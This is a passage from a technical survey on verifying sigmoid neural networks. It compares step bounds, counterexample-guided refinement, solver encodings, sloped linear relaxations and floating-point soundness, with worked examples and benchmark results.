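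### What to do with a spurious counterexample

With the original four cut points, the claim y < 0.25 fails the check because the last case allows outputs up to 0.2583. The solver can return x = 0.875 with a₁ = 0.88 and a₂ = 0.625, which gives y = 0.255. This counterexample is spurious, because the real network outputs σ(0.75) − σ(0.875) ≈ −0.027 at that input. With the three extra cut points, no case exceeds 0.1086, so the formula has no solution, which proves the claim.

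Pulina and Tacchella automated this exchange in 2010 in a tool called NeVer, which repeats these steps:

1. Build steps of fixed width p, starting at 0.5.
2. Ask the solver HySAT for an input that takes the output outside the permitted range.
3. If no solution exists, report that the network is safe.
4. Otherwise, take the midpoint of the input intervals that HySAT returns and run the real network on it. If the output is outside the range, report that the network is unsafe.
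5. If the output is inside the range, divide p by 1.1 and start again.

An "unsafe" result from this loop always includes an input that the real network gets wrong. If the midpoint satisfies the bounds, another point in the returned intervals may still violate them, but missing that point only adds another round.

The loop narrows every piece of every neuron, wherever the counterexample lies. Pulina and Tacchella therefore describe the refinement as triggered by a counterexample rather than guided by it. Guided refinement can avoid much of this narrowing. In the small network, one extra cut point at 1 in the first neuron is enough to prove y < 0.25, because it lowers the upper end of the last case from 0.2583 to 0.1086 and the other three are already below 0.25. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses the counterexample to guide refinement, adding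 two-segment linear bounds that exclude it.

For some true claims, the loop never terminates. One is y ≤ 0 for the small network, which splitting the input could not prove either. Near x = 1, where y reaches 0, both activations lie in pieces of positive height, so the steps always allow a₁ to be slightly larger than a₂, however narrow the pieces become.

### The robot-arm experiments

Pulina and Tacchella tested NeVer on their robot-arm network, which has three hidden neurons and learned from positions within 0.35 m of the centre. They asked for the smallest symmetric range that contains every prediction:

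| Range (m) | Result | Rounds | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 |

The true limit lies between 0.55 and 0.575 m, and the proven range is 64% wider than the range the training data covers. The most rounds were needed close to the limit, where a small amount of looseness changes the result. At ±0.575 m, the pieces had shrunk to a width of about 0.19 by the last round.

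The solver returned an input where the network's error was larger than any found in cross-validation, which tests each example on a network trained without it. The typical cross-validation error was 0.024 m and the largest was 0.123 m. At the solver's input, the network predicted 0.484 m where the simulator gave 0.17 m, an error of 0.31 m. This input was spurious for the range being tested, ±0.575, but the network's error was still serious.

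Starting with narrow pieces turned out to be a bad idea. For the range ±0.65, which pieces of width 0.5 already prove, Pulina and Tacchella measured:

| Piece width p | Variables | Clauses | HySAT time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 s |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 s |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

The solver breaks the formula into "or" statements called clauses. Each time the width was cut tenfold, the number of clauses grew by a factor of 12 to 15, but the running time grew by a factor of more than 200 the first time and more than 3,000 the second. The number of combinations of pieces explains much of this. In the paper's construction, a neuron has roughly 10, 180 and 2,700 pieces at the three widths, so three neurons have about a thousand, 6 million and 20 billion combinations.

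### Retraining on spurious counterexamples

Since a spurious counterexample can still show where a network is weak, Pulina and Tacchella added one to the training data with the simulator's correct answer and trained a new network. Its provable range was ±0.4, down from ±0.575. For comparison, they trained ten networks with one random input added instead, and the tightest ranges they could prove for these were between ±0.47 and ±0.6. A second round reduced the range to ±0.355, compared with ±0.4 to ±0.56 for ten new comparison networks.

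The evidence is limited because each round has only one network trained on a counterexample. Still, if the choice of input made no difference, that network would have only a 1 in 121 chance of being the best of eleven in both rounds. Some of the gain probably comes from retraining alone, because a random input also tightened the range in some comparison networks.

The correct answer is usually unavailable, so the automated version labels the counterexample with the network's own output and retrains inside the loop. This version proved the ±0.45 range in three rounds and 3.11 seconds, but Pulina and Tacchella don't report comparing it with random inputs. When they kept p at 0.5 and relied on retraining alone, the same proof took 36 rounds and 59 seconds. By then the added points equaled a quarter of the original data, which created a high risk of overfitting. They also found cases where adding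 an example made a previously provable range unprovable, and they had no theory for why the method works.

Retraining inside the loop is practical only for networks that train quickly. The network in the original paper took 0.64 seconds to train, and *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* expresses doubt that the method would suit networks that take days. It also points out that a program could simply clamp the output to the permitted range.

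Pulina and Tacchella (2012) followed up with *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks*, an extensive comparison of the SMT solvers of the time. It kept the requirement that outputs stay within a fixed range and added local properties, which concern inputs in a particular region, and global sensitivity. Leofante and colleagues later wrote that the encoding hardly scales to deep networks.

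### Steps against a built-in sigmoid

HySAT's successor, iSAT, accepts exponentials, which allowed Grundt and colleagues to test whether steps help a solver that doesn't need them. They compared three ways of giving it the sigmoid:

- A built-in rule bounds a by evaluating σ at the ends of the interval for z, and bounds z by evaluating the inverse of σ at the ends of the interval for a. If a lies in [0.6, 0.7], for example, z must lie between about 0.405 and 0.848.
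- A composed formula, 1 = a·(1 + exp(−z)), relies on iSAT's existing rules for multiplication, addition and the exponential.
- The steps come from the 34-piece table with equal input spacing.

The test networks advise a train on emergency braking. Each takes the speed of the train, its position and the position of a train standing ahead, and has one output for braking and one against. The 16 networks had two to five hidden layers of 12 to 100 neurons, or 24 to 500 hidden neurons in all. The solver looked for an input at which the vote against braking wins, in four settings:

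- A: no restriction on the inputs.
- B: the train ahead really is ahead.
- C: the trains are 20 km apart. Stopping from the top speed of 83.4 m/s takes about 5 km, so braking is unnecessary and the solver should find such inputs.
- D: the speed is above 25 m/s and both positions are below 800 m. With a safety distance of 400 m, the train has less than 400 m to stop and needs more than 446 m, so the right advice is always to brake.

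This gives 64 runs for each encoding, with a limit of four hours per run. The total times include four hours for every run that reached the limit, and the last column excludes those hours.

| Encoding | Runs finished | Total time | Average per finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in rule | 36 | 4.87 days | about 8 minutes |
| Composed formula | 32 | 5.74 days | about 18 minutes |
| Steps | 26 | 7.14 days | about 45 minutes |

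On many runs the steps took at least ten times as long as the built-in rule, although on some they were much faster. Grundt and colleagues do not say how many runs were faster or what those runs had in common. Even a finished run can be inconclusive, because iSAT often returns only a candidate solution, a set of intervals that may or may not contain an actual solution.

In setting D, the solver proved that two networks always advise braking, one with two layers of 25 neurons and one with two layers of 50, using either the built-in rule or the composed formula. Using the steps, it proved this for none of the 16 networks. It timed out on one of those two and ended with a candidate solution on the other. That candidate must be spurious, since the other encodings had been used to prove that no violation exists.

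Grundt and colleagues suspect that the many pieces make the logical part of the problem much harder, but they did not test this and dropped the steps from their later experiments. Their explanation fits the timeout. The spurious candidate suggests that loose bounds are a second cause. iSAT can split an interval anywhere and evaluate the sigmoid at the new endpoints, whereas a fixed table cannot tighten its bounds within a piece.

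The comparison also put steps at a disadvantage. Grundt and colleagues didn't refine the table after finding a spurious candidate, whereas NeVer would have, and they spaced the inputs equally, which wasted many of the pieces. A solver restricted to linear arithmetic also can't use either of the winning encodings. The result is therefore a good reason not to give steps of this kind to a solver that handles the exponential itself, but it is weak evidence about other solvers.

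The built-in rule's lead over the composed formula was less consistent. Grundt and colleagues fixed a flaw in how iSAT prepares long sums, then ran a harder braking test. iSAT proved six networks safe with the built-in rule and two with the composed formula. On 360 questions about handwritten digits, it found 119 proofs with the rule and 118 with the formula.

### How the number of cases grows

A network of n neurons with k pieces each has up to kⁿ combinations of pieces. The smallest braking network has 24 neurons, so 34 pieces per neuron give up to about 6 × 10³⁶ combinations. ReLU neurons, which have two pieces each, would give up to about 17 million. Albarghouthi identifies the choice between pieces as the main source of difficulty, since linear constraints without any "or" take only polynomial time to solve.

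Far fewer combinations can actually occur, particularly in the first hidden layer of a network with few inputs. Each cut point of a neuron in that layer marks a flat boundary in the input space. Geometry limits the number of regions that m such boundaries can create in d dimensions to

1 + m + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries out of m. Twelve neurons with 33 cut points each have 396 boundaries, which divide a three-dimensional input space into at most about 10.4 million regions, compared with 34¹² ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations on paper. With 784 pixels as inputs, the limit is useless. It doesn't carry over to later layers either, because the steps let each activation vary within its interval, which adds freedom that the original inputs did not have.

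Computing bounds before the search begins removes many pieces. In the small network, which has five pieces per neuron, the limits on z₁ and z₂ reduce 25 combinations to six. If the limits leave a neuron with a single piece, the solver doesn't have to split that neuron into cases. For the 24-neuron network, cutting the average from 34 pieces per neuron to 4 would reduce the number of combinations to about 3 × 10¹⁴, which is still far too many to list but leaves a much smaller space to search.

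The solver can repeat the calculation after each choice. Choosing z₁ ≤ −0.5 leaves only one possible piece for z₂, as does choosing z₁ ≥ 0.5. The middle piece of z₁ leaves both pieces of z₂ possible, so the table has four cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes alternating between splitting and tightening, known as branch and bound, as a key technique in several verifiers. Tightening slows the growth of the search tree, but the growth is still exponential.

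### Steps in mixed-integer solvers

A mixed-integer solver optimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. It can find the largest y directly, while an SMT solver must test one threshold at a time. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses step bounds with such solvers under the name Step-Env, and computes the limits on each pre-activation with interval arithmetic.

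One of its two encodings, called one-hot, gives every piece i a variable bᵢ that is 0 or 1 and requires the bᵢ to add up to 1. If piece i runs from cᵢ to cᵢ₊₁, linear constraints can then express the steps of an increasing activation f:

- Σ bᵢcᵢ ≤ z ≤ Σ bᵢcᵢ₊₁
- Σ bᵢf(cᵢ) ≤ a ≤ Σ bᵢf(cᵢ₊₁)

The single bᵢ that equals 1 selects the ends of its piece and the matching steps. All the cᵢ must be finite, so the method needs proven limits on z. These limits must be correct because the constraints exclude every pre-activation beyond them. An alternative is logarithmic encoding, which numbers the pieces in binary, so 34 pieces need 6 variables instead of 34.

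The solver first lets the bᵢ take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program. If any bᵢ is fractional in the solution, the solver picks one and creates two branches, setting it to 0 in one and 1 in the other. It drops any branch whose bound shows that it cannot improve on the best solution found so far.

Step-Env also covers activations that both fall and rise, by writing them as the difference of two non-decreasing functions. For example, SiLU equals (SiLU(x) + 0.11x) − 0.11x. The first term never decreases, because SiLU's slope stays above −0.11, and the second is linear, so it needs no steps. The gap between the upper and lower steps shrinks in proportion to the width of the widest piece. This makes the method asymptotically complete, meaning that it proves any property that holds with some margin once the pieces are narrow enough.

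*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) replaces each activation with connected straight segments plus an error variable with a proven bound. A step function can be written the same way using flat segments. On each step, the activation equals the step's middle value plus an error of at most half the step's height. Sloped segments follow the curve more closely, so fewer are needed for the same error. Tools built for ReLU networks, such as Reluplex and Marabou, can handle sloped segments with one extra bounded variable per neuron.

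## Choosing between steps, endpoint evaluation and sloped lines

Most verifiers for large networks start by enclosing each activation between one straight line above and one below, without splitting it into cases. Both lines can slope. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), the two standard methods of this kind, construct equivalent bounds. Sloped lines rise with the input, so they preserve part of the relation between a neuron's pre-activation and its output, which the horizontal edges of a rectangle do not.

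### Where the lines go

The sigmoid curves upwards to the left of 0 and downwards to the right, so the lines depend on where the pre-activation interval [l, u] lies. Each is either a chord joining the curve's points at l and u, or a tangent, which touches the curve at one point and has the same slope there.

- If l ≥ 0, the chord is the lower bound, and a tangent at any point of [l, u] is an upper bound.
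- If u ≤ 0, the chord is the upper bound, and a tangent at any point of [l, u] is a lower bound.
- If l < 0 < u, the steepest useful upper line starts at the curve's left end and touches the curve at a point d to the right of 0. Tangents between d and u are also upper bounds. The lower line mirrors this from the right end.

On [−1, 1], d is about 0.488. No simple formula gives d, so LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, find it by binary search in a stored table of sigmoid values. The calculation is easier if the program chooses the slope m first. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, solve σ′(x) = m and get

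σ(x) = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m).

The plus sign gives the point where the upper line touches the curve, and the minus sign gives the point where the lower line does. For m = 0.2, these points are about 0.962 and −0.962.

The third case has an exception. On [−5, 0.5], the chord lies above the whole curve and is the best upper line, although LeCates and Wu state that the chord cannot be a bound when the interval contains 0. Their rule has the upper line touch the curve at x = 1.76, outside the interval. The resulting line is sound but reaches 0.695 at x = 0.5, where the chord gives the exact value, 0.622.

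A tangent at 0.5 would be a worse mistake, since it falls to −0.67 at x = −5 and cuts through the curve. A program can test for this by computing the value at l of the tangent drawn at u. If that value is on or below the curve, the chord is the upper bound.

### Area on a narrow interval

On the pre-activation interval [1, 1.5], the sigmoid rises by 0.0865, so a single rectangle has an area of 0.5 × 0.0865 ≈ 0.0433. The chord and the tangent at the midpoint, 1.25, are about 0.003 apart and enclose an area of about 0.0015, which is 29 times smaller.

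Cutting the interval into k equally wide steps divides the rectangle's area by exactly k, because the step heights still add up to the same rise. Matching the area between the two lines would take 29 steps. Lines also improve faster as intervals shrink, because halving a short interval cuts the rectangle's area to about a quarter and the area between the lines to about an eighth.

However, the lines give a slightly looser range for this one neuron than endpoint evaluation does. The tangent reaches 0.8206 at x = 1.5, while endpoint evaluation gives the exact maximum, 0.8176. The smaller area helps only if later calculations use the slopes.

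### Carrying the lines back to the inputs

Those later calculations are known as back-substitution. They start from an expression for the output and rewrite it, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. For the small network y = σ(2x − 1) − σ(x) on [0, 1], with a₁ and a₂ as the two activations, the upper bound takes three steps:

1. Replace the activations. In y = a₁ − a₂, a₁ has a positive coefficient, so its upper line replaces it: a₁ ≤ 0.2689 + 0.2357(z₁ + 1). The coefficient of a₂ is negative, so its lower line replaces it: a₂ ≥ 0.5 + 0.2311z₂.
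2. Insert z₁ = 2x − 1 and z₂ = x. This gives y ≤ −0.2311 + 0.2403x.
3. Choose the end of the input interval that makes the right-hand side largest. At x = 1 it is 0.0092.

In the second step, the two contributions of x, 0.4714 and −0.2311, partly cancel, which cannot happen in interval propagation.

With the midpoint tangent as the upper line for a₂, the same procedure gives a lower bound of −0.2453. The enclosure [−0.2453, 0.0092] is about 10% wider than the true range, whereas the one from endpoint evaluation is three times as wide.

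The bound is sound because each replacement can only raise the expression, and inserting the weighted sums leaves it unchanged. Kern and colleagues prove the general case by applying this argument backwards through the layers.

The sloped lines for a hidden neuron require bounds on its pre-activation, which the program computes with a separate back-substitution starting at that neuron. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

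### The smallest area is not always best

The upper line for a₁ touched the curve at 0.488 because that choice encloses the least area. A tangent at 1 encloses more, but it is exact at x = 1, where y is largest. It gives

y ≤ −0.1622 + 0.1622x,

which is at most 0 on [0, 1]. In exact arithmetic, this single pass proves y ≤ 0, which neither splitting the input nor refining the steps could ever prove. Using the tangent at z₁ = −1 below a₁ and the tangent at z₂ = 0 above a₂ makes the lower bound exact too, so the enclosure equals the true range.

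*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the choice of sloped lines determines whether a proof succeeds. The network has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two sigmoid neurons with pre-activations in [−2, 2], and the property to prove is that the difference between its two outputs is positive. Least-area lines bound the difference to [−0.079, 6.073], which includes negative values, so they don't prove the property. Tangents at the ends of the pre-activation intervals bound it to [0.177, 5.817], which proves it. At a pre-activation of 2, the upper tangent equals the sigmoid's value of 0.881, while the least-area upper line is at 0.935.

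They also compared three tools with different rules for choosing lines on 20 networks, measuring the largest input change against which each tool could prove robustness. VeriNet came first on 13 networks and DeepCert on seven, and their results never differed by more than 3%.

Their tool, NeWise, increased this radius by up to 251% where they could prove that its lines were the best possible, and by up to 122% on convolutional networks. One of the proven cases is a network with only non-negative weights. Endpoint evaluation is already exact for each output there, but lines can still help when the property compares two outputs.

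### What tuning the lines achieves

Since the best lines depend on the whole network, newer tools adjust them during the proof. α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and changes them gradually to tighten the final bound. Every permitted slope gives a sound bound, so the program can stop at any time.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derived a formula for the intercept of a sigmoid tangent from its slope, which lets a program tune the slope directly. They compared their method, α-sig, with α-CROWN on random, untrained networks with four sigmoid layers. In the experiment with equally distributed weights:

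- With 50 to 1,000 neurons per layer, α-sig gave tighter bounds on all 20 networks, but by at most 1.3%.
- With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, its bounds ranged from 33% looser to 28% tighter.

The larger benefit was speed. Average times were 0.1 to 10 seconds for α-sig and 37 to 83 seconds for α-CROWN.

In a second experiment with smaller weights, α-sig was up to 32% looser on the small networks. Chevalier and colleagues attribute this to the pre-activation limits, which they computed for α-sig with plain interval propagation, while α-CROWN computed tighter ones. Even the best lines can give looser bounds than ordinary lines if the interval they are fitted to is too wide.

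Better bounds do not always produce many more proofs. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used an automated optimiser, with 150 trials per image, to choose the two numbers that control the search for tangent points. The paper tested 16 combinations of network and input radius on 100 images each.

The average lower bound improved by 25%, but the number of proofs rose only from 252 to 260. A proof requires a lower bound above zero, and many bounds were far below zero. In the setting with the largest improvement, the average bound rose from −15.6 to −5.5, which added one proof.

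The most recent figures for both sigmoid and tanh come from Kern and colleagues. They tested networks with six layers of 500 neurons on 100 images of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Their method, SLiR, chooses a slope and then shifts the line just far enough that it doesn't cross the curve.

| Method | Sigmoid: images proved | Tanh: images proved | Total time, sigmoid | Total time, tanh |
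|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, before tuning | 27 | 10 | 16 s | 19 s |
| α-CROWN, after tuning | 33 | 20 | 3,185 s | 3,579 s |
| SLiR, before tuning | 29 | 16 | 205 s | 201 s |
| SLiR, after tuning | 33 | 21 | 4,966 s | 4,953 s |

Tuning α-CROWN took almost 200 times as long as computing the initial lines. It doubled the number of proofs for tanh but added only six for the sigmoid. After tuning, the two methods were nearly equal, so on these networks the remaining failures probably have little to do with how each method constructs its lines.

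The construction matters more for less common activations. On a convolutional network with SiLU activations, tuned SLiR proved 76 of 100 images robust and tuned α-CROWN proved 47. An attack found violations on 14 of the images, so no sound method could have proved more than 86.

Competition results also favour methods that preserve relations between neurons. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks α,β-CROWN, which combines tuned lines with case splitting, first of seven tools. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes (shapes that generalise boxes and record linear relations), came third. Both tools placed the same in the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues. These rankings combine scores from many kinds of network, so they are only indirect evidence about the sigmoid and tanh.

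### When lines lose their advantage

Lines work well on short intervals because a smooth curve is nearly straight there. Over a wide interval, the sigmoid has two flat ends and a steep middle, so no single line fits it closely. The table compares the least-area lines on [−L, L] with the rectangle from endpoint evaluation.

| Pre-activation interval | Upper line touches the curve at | Area between the lines, as a share of the rectangle | Equal-height steps needed to match it |
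|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.49 | 2% | 50 |
| [−5, 5] | 1.76 | 27% | 4 |
| [−10, 10] | 2.44 | 48% | 3 |
| [−20, 20] | 3.10 | 66% | 2 |

N steps of equal height cover exactly 1/N of the rectangle's area, however wide the interval is, which gives the last column. Each step has 1/N of the rectangle's height, and the steps' widths add up to its full width.

On [−10, 10], the least-area upper line also reaches 1.48 at the right end, although the sigmoid never exceeds 1. A tangent at 10 avoids this, but its slope is only 0.000045, so it is almost the same as the top of the rectangle, and back-substitution then carries almost no information about the inputs.

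Chevalier and colleagues note that the sloped lines collapse to a box when the pre-activation bounds are infinite. In one of their runs, CROWN stopped with an error because the pre-activation bounds were too loose for the sigmoid.

Step bounds enclose a smaller area than a single rectangle only if the method treats the pieces as separate cases. Otherwise, the lowest and highest steps become the output limits for an interval that touches all N pieces, which gives the whole rectangle again. Zhang and colleagues reject bounds with several pieces because the number of constraints grows exponentially from layer to layer.

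Case splitting also tightens sloped lines. Cutting [−10, 10] at 0 and fitting new lines to each half reduces the area between them from 48% to 24% of the rectangle. Two cases with lines then enclose about as much area as four cases with steps. α,β-CROWN splits sigmoids this way when a single pass fails.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* applies counterexample-guided refinement to S-shaped activations. This method adds cases only where a loose bound has prevented a proof.

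### A decision procedure

The choice depends first on the function that the deployed program computes. If its activation is a lookup table or is piecewise constant, steps that match it are the better choice, since bounds calculated for the smooth sigmoid can be unsound for that program.

Relations between neurons can still be useful in such a network, and the shifting method of Kern and colleagues can recover them. It places lines around an envelope made of straight segments, which can have jumps between them. Steps are an envelope of this kind with flat segments. For an upper line of positive slope m, set the intercept to the largest value of

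(upper step) − m × (left end of the piece)

over all pieces that the pre-activation interval touches, cutting off the first piece at l. The lower line uses the smallest value of (lower step) − m × (right end of the piece), with the last piece cut off at u. These lines are sound for both the table and the sigmoid. Each is at most one step height further out than a line fitted to the smooth curve, which is 0.01 for the table with samples 0.04 apart.

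If the program evaluates a smooth activation, endpoint evaluation is a good first choice because it is quick and its intervals are useful as initial limits for the other methods. If it doesn't prove the property, the next option is sloped lines, first without tuning and then with it. If that fails too, the remaining option is to split the input or the activations. It is best to keep the tighter limit from the two methods at every neuron, because lines can overshoot where endpoint evaluation is exact.

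Steps are a good choice for a smooth activation when the solver accepts only linear constraints with cases. The encoding can begin with a few pieces per neuron, inside limits computed in advance, with cut points added where spurious counterexamples appear. If the solver can evaluate the sigmoid itself, its built-in rule is the better choice, since it finished more runs than steps did in the train-braking tests.

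| Bounds | Best use | Cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint evaluation | A quick forward pass, or bounds at every training step | About two ordinary passes through the network | The output interval is wide for the whole box but narrow for a single input |
| Sloped lines | Networks where the effects of shared inputs partly cancel | Time grows with the square of the number of layers, and tuning can take 200 times as long as one pass | Pre-activation intervals extend beyond about ±5, slopes are close to zero, or tuning stalls before the proof succeeds |
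| Steps | Lookup tables, piecewise-constant activations, and solvers limited to linear constraints with cases | Up to kⁿ combinations for n neurons with k pieces each | The output interval is wide even for a single input, the solver times out, or spurious counterexamples keep appearing |

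## Keeping the bounds sound on real computers, and checking them

A correct method can still give unsound bounds if someone rounds a number the wrong way. The standard textbook example of step bounds contains such an error. Albarghouthi writes the four rectangles around the sigmoid as a formula for a solver, using 0.26 for σ(−1) and 0.73 for σ(1). The true values are about 0.2689 and 0.7311, so both printed numbers are slightly too small to be sound upper bounds, though they still work as lower bounds.

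### Inputs that the printed formula loses

| Piece | Printed bounds on the output y | Inputs wrongly excluded | Repaired bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | 0 < y ≤ 0.26 | about −1.046 to −1 | 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.27 |
| −1 < x ≤ 0 | 0.26 < y ≤ 0.5 | none | 0.26 ≤ y ≤ 0.5 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | 0.5 < y ≤ 0.73 | about 0.9946 to 1 | 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.74 |
| x > 1 | 0.73 < y < 1 | none | 0.73 ≤ y ≤ 1 |

The excluded inputs are those where the curve is above the printed upper step. The curve reaches 0.26 at ln(0.26/0.74) ≈ −1.046 and 0.73 at ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.9946.

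These gaps are narrow, but a solver can "prove" false statements inside them. For example, suppose a network has a single sigmoid neuron with weight 1 and bias 0, its input ranges over [−1.04, −1], and the claim is that its output y never exceeds 0.26. With the printed formula, the solver finds no solution with y above 0.26, so it reports the claim as proved. The real outputs run from 0.2611 to 0.2689, so the claim is false for every input in the range.

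The error gets worse if the program also passes the solver the sound bound y ≥ 0.2611 from endpoint evaluation. No value of y then satisfies both constraints, so the solver "proves" any statement about this box, including false ones.

Rounding to the nearest hundredth would not help. It turns σ(−1) into 0.27, which is a safe upper step to the left of −1. As a lower step to the right of −1, however, 0.27 is too high for inputs between −1 and about −0.9946. Unless the program can store σ(c) exactly, each cut point c needs two stored values, one just below σ(c) and one just above. Outward rounding produces this pair. For σ(−1), the pair is 0.26 and 0.27 with two decimals, and 0.2689 and 0.2690 with four.

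The general formula in the same chapter is correct on this point because it uses the symbol f(cᵢ) instead of digits. The error appears only when someone replaces the symbols with digits, which every program has to do. The chapter's closing notes warn that real programs use finite precision, and that networks verified in exact arithmetic may not be robust at the bit level.

Tables with equal output spacing need a different repair. There the heights, such as 0.75, are exact and the cut points are not. The sigmoid reaches 0.75 at ln 3 ≈ 1.09861. A program that stores this as 1.0986 and applies the rule "if z ≥ 1.0986, then a ≥ 0.75" excludes the true value at 1.0986, which is about 0.749998. The safe version uses two cut points:

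- if z ≥ 1.0987, then a ≥ 0.75
- if z ≤ 1.0986, then a ≤ 0.75

Between 1.0986 and 1.0987 neither rule applies, so only the looser bounds from the neighbouring cut points hold there.

### Rounding every operation outward

Besides rounding in the steps, a computer rounds most of the products and sums in the weighted-sum rule, because a 64-bit floating-point number holds only 53 significant binary digits. The program must round every product and partial sum, including the sum that adds the bias, down when computing the lower end of a pre-activation interval and up when computing the upper end.

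Most processors can switch the rounding direction. Where that is inconvenient, a program can round to nearest and then move the result outward to the next floating-point number. This is safe for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as long as nothing overflows, because the exact result lies between the two neighbours of the rounded one. In the solver iSAT, Grundt and colleagues round the ends of the sigmoid's intervals outward to the next floating-point number.

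For example, the exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1, but a program using ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic returns 0, because it can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. With outward rounding, the addition gives the interval [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2], and subtracting 2⁵³ gives [0, 2], which contains the exact answer.

The centre-and-radius form needs extra care because rounding the centre shifts the whole interval. Suppose a computer keeps one significant digit and has to store [0.1, 0.2]. The centre, 0.15, rounds to 0.2 and the radius is 0.05, so the stored interval is [0.15, 0.25], which leaves out the values below 0.15. The program should round the centre first and then compute a radius that reaches both original ends from there. Here that radius is 0.1, which gives [0.1, 0.3]. Multiplying the weights by the centre also introduces a rounding error, which the program has to add to the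 radius.

The exponential is harder because the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes the rounding of the basic operations but only recommends correct rounding for functions such as e^x. Moving one floating-point number outward is therefore not enough unless someone has proved how accurate the library's exponential is. Given a proven limit η on its relative error, computing sound bounds on the sigmoid takes four steps, shown here for σ(1) with η = 0.0001 and a library that returns 0.3679 for e^(−1).

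1. Divide the returned value by 1 + η and by 1 − η. The true exponential lies between 0.36786 and 0.36794.
2. Round outward, here to [0.3678, 0.3680].
3. Add 1, which gives [1.3678, 1.3680].
4. Take reciprocals, which swaps the ends, and round outward again. The result is [0.7309, 0.7312].

A relative error of η in the exponential changes the sigmoid by only about σ(x)(1 − σ(x))η, which is at most η/4. Most of the result's width here comes from keeping only four decimals.

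A step table needs these calculations only once per cut point. A program can do them in advance with a library such as Arb, which returns a proven error bound with every value. George and colleagues use Arb this way for functions like the exponential, because their numerical tests showed that evaluating such a function at the ends of an interval does not reliably enclose its values there.

The outer pieces must include 0 and 1, because rounded sigmoid values reach both. A program that computes 1/(1 + e^(−x)) returns exactly 1 once x exceeds about 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic, or about 16.6 in 32-bit. It returns exactly 0 when e^(−x) overflows, which happens when x is below about −710 in 64-bit arithmetic, or about −89 in 32-bit. Albarghouthi's last line requires y < 1, so it excludes the 1 that real programs return. Grundt and colleagues' outer boxes include both 0 and 1.

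Overflow can also produce NaN, the floating-point code for an undefined result such as ∞ − ∞. Every size comparison with NaN is false, so a check written as "reject if the upper end is above the limit" accepts NaN, while "accept only if the upper end is at or below the limit" rejects it. Hwang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining interval arithmetic so that any operation that could yield NaN returns the set of all floating-point values.

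### The ideal network and the program that runs

These precautions protect bounds on the ideal network, which computes with real numbers, but the program that runs is a different function. Suppose a program takes a sigmoid output y and computes ln(1 − y). For inputs x in [30, 40], one can correctly prove that the ideal y is always below 1 and the logarithm never falls below about −40. At x = 40, however, the 64-bit program gets y = 1 and returns −∞.

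The verifier's rounding and order of addition determine whether an interval covers the ideal network, the program or both. The table applies four methods to the terms 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³. The ideal sum is 1, but the program adds from left to right and gets 0.

| How the verifier computes | Interval | Contains the ideal value, 1 | Contains the program's value, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward rounding, same order as the program | [0, 2] | yes | yes |
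| Outward rounding, adding 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ first | [1, 1] | yes | no |
| The program's own rounding, same order | [0, 0] | no | yes |
| Exact sum, widened by a limit on rounding error in any order | about [−5, 7] | yes | yes |

The second row is a small case of a theorem in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Outward rounding always encloses the ideal value, whatever the order of the additions. It also encloses the program's value if the verifier adds in the same order as the program. At each addition, rounding down gives at most what the program gets, and a smaller partial sum never leads to a larger one later. The lower end therefore stays at or below the program's result. The same argument, with rounding up, keeps the upper end at or above it.

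If the program may add terms in any order, then for some inputs and some order used by the verifier, the verifier's interval misses a possible output. The paper proves this for sums of constants, a special case of neural networks. Sloped-line methods have the same problem, because on such sums they reduce to interval arithmetic. Sorting the terms does not help either. The paper shows that adding them in decreasing order, by value or by absolute value, can fail to give the smallest possible result, and it conjectures that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

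The order of addition varies in practice. Graphics processors add many terms in parallel, and in the paper's experiments, changing the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) from 1 to 10 altered results on the same hardware. None of the well-known verifiers the paper tested gave reliable guarantees across different precisions and orders of addition.

The third row matches the definition Hwang and colleagues use in their theorem on floating-point networks, with additions from left to right and correctly rounded activations. It gives the tightest interval for the program but no guarantee for the ideal network.

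### Ways to restore the guarantee

*No Soundness in the Real World* identifies two kinds of deployment for which sound verification is possible, though it does not offer a verifier that solves the problem. One is a deterministic program, where the order of operations, precision and rounding never change. Interval propagation is sound for such a program if it matches all three. The guarantee covers only that configuration, so updating the numerical library or changing the batch size can invalidate it.

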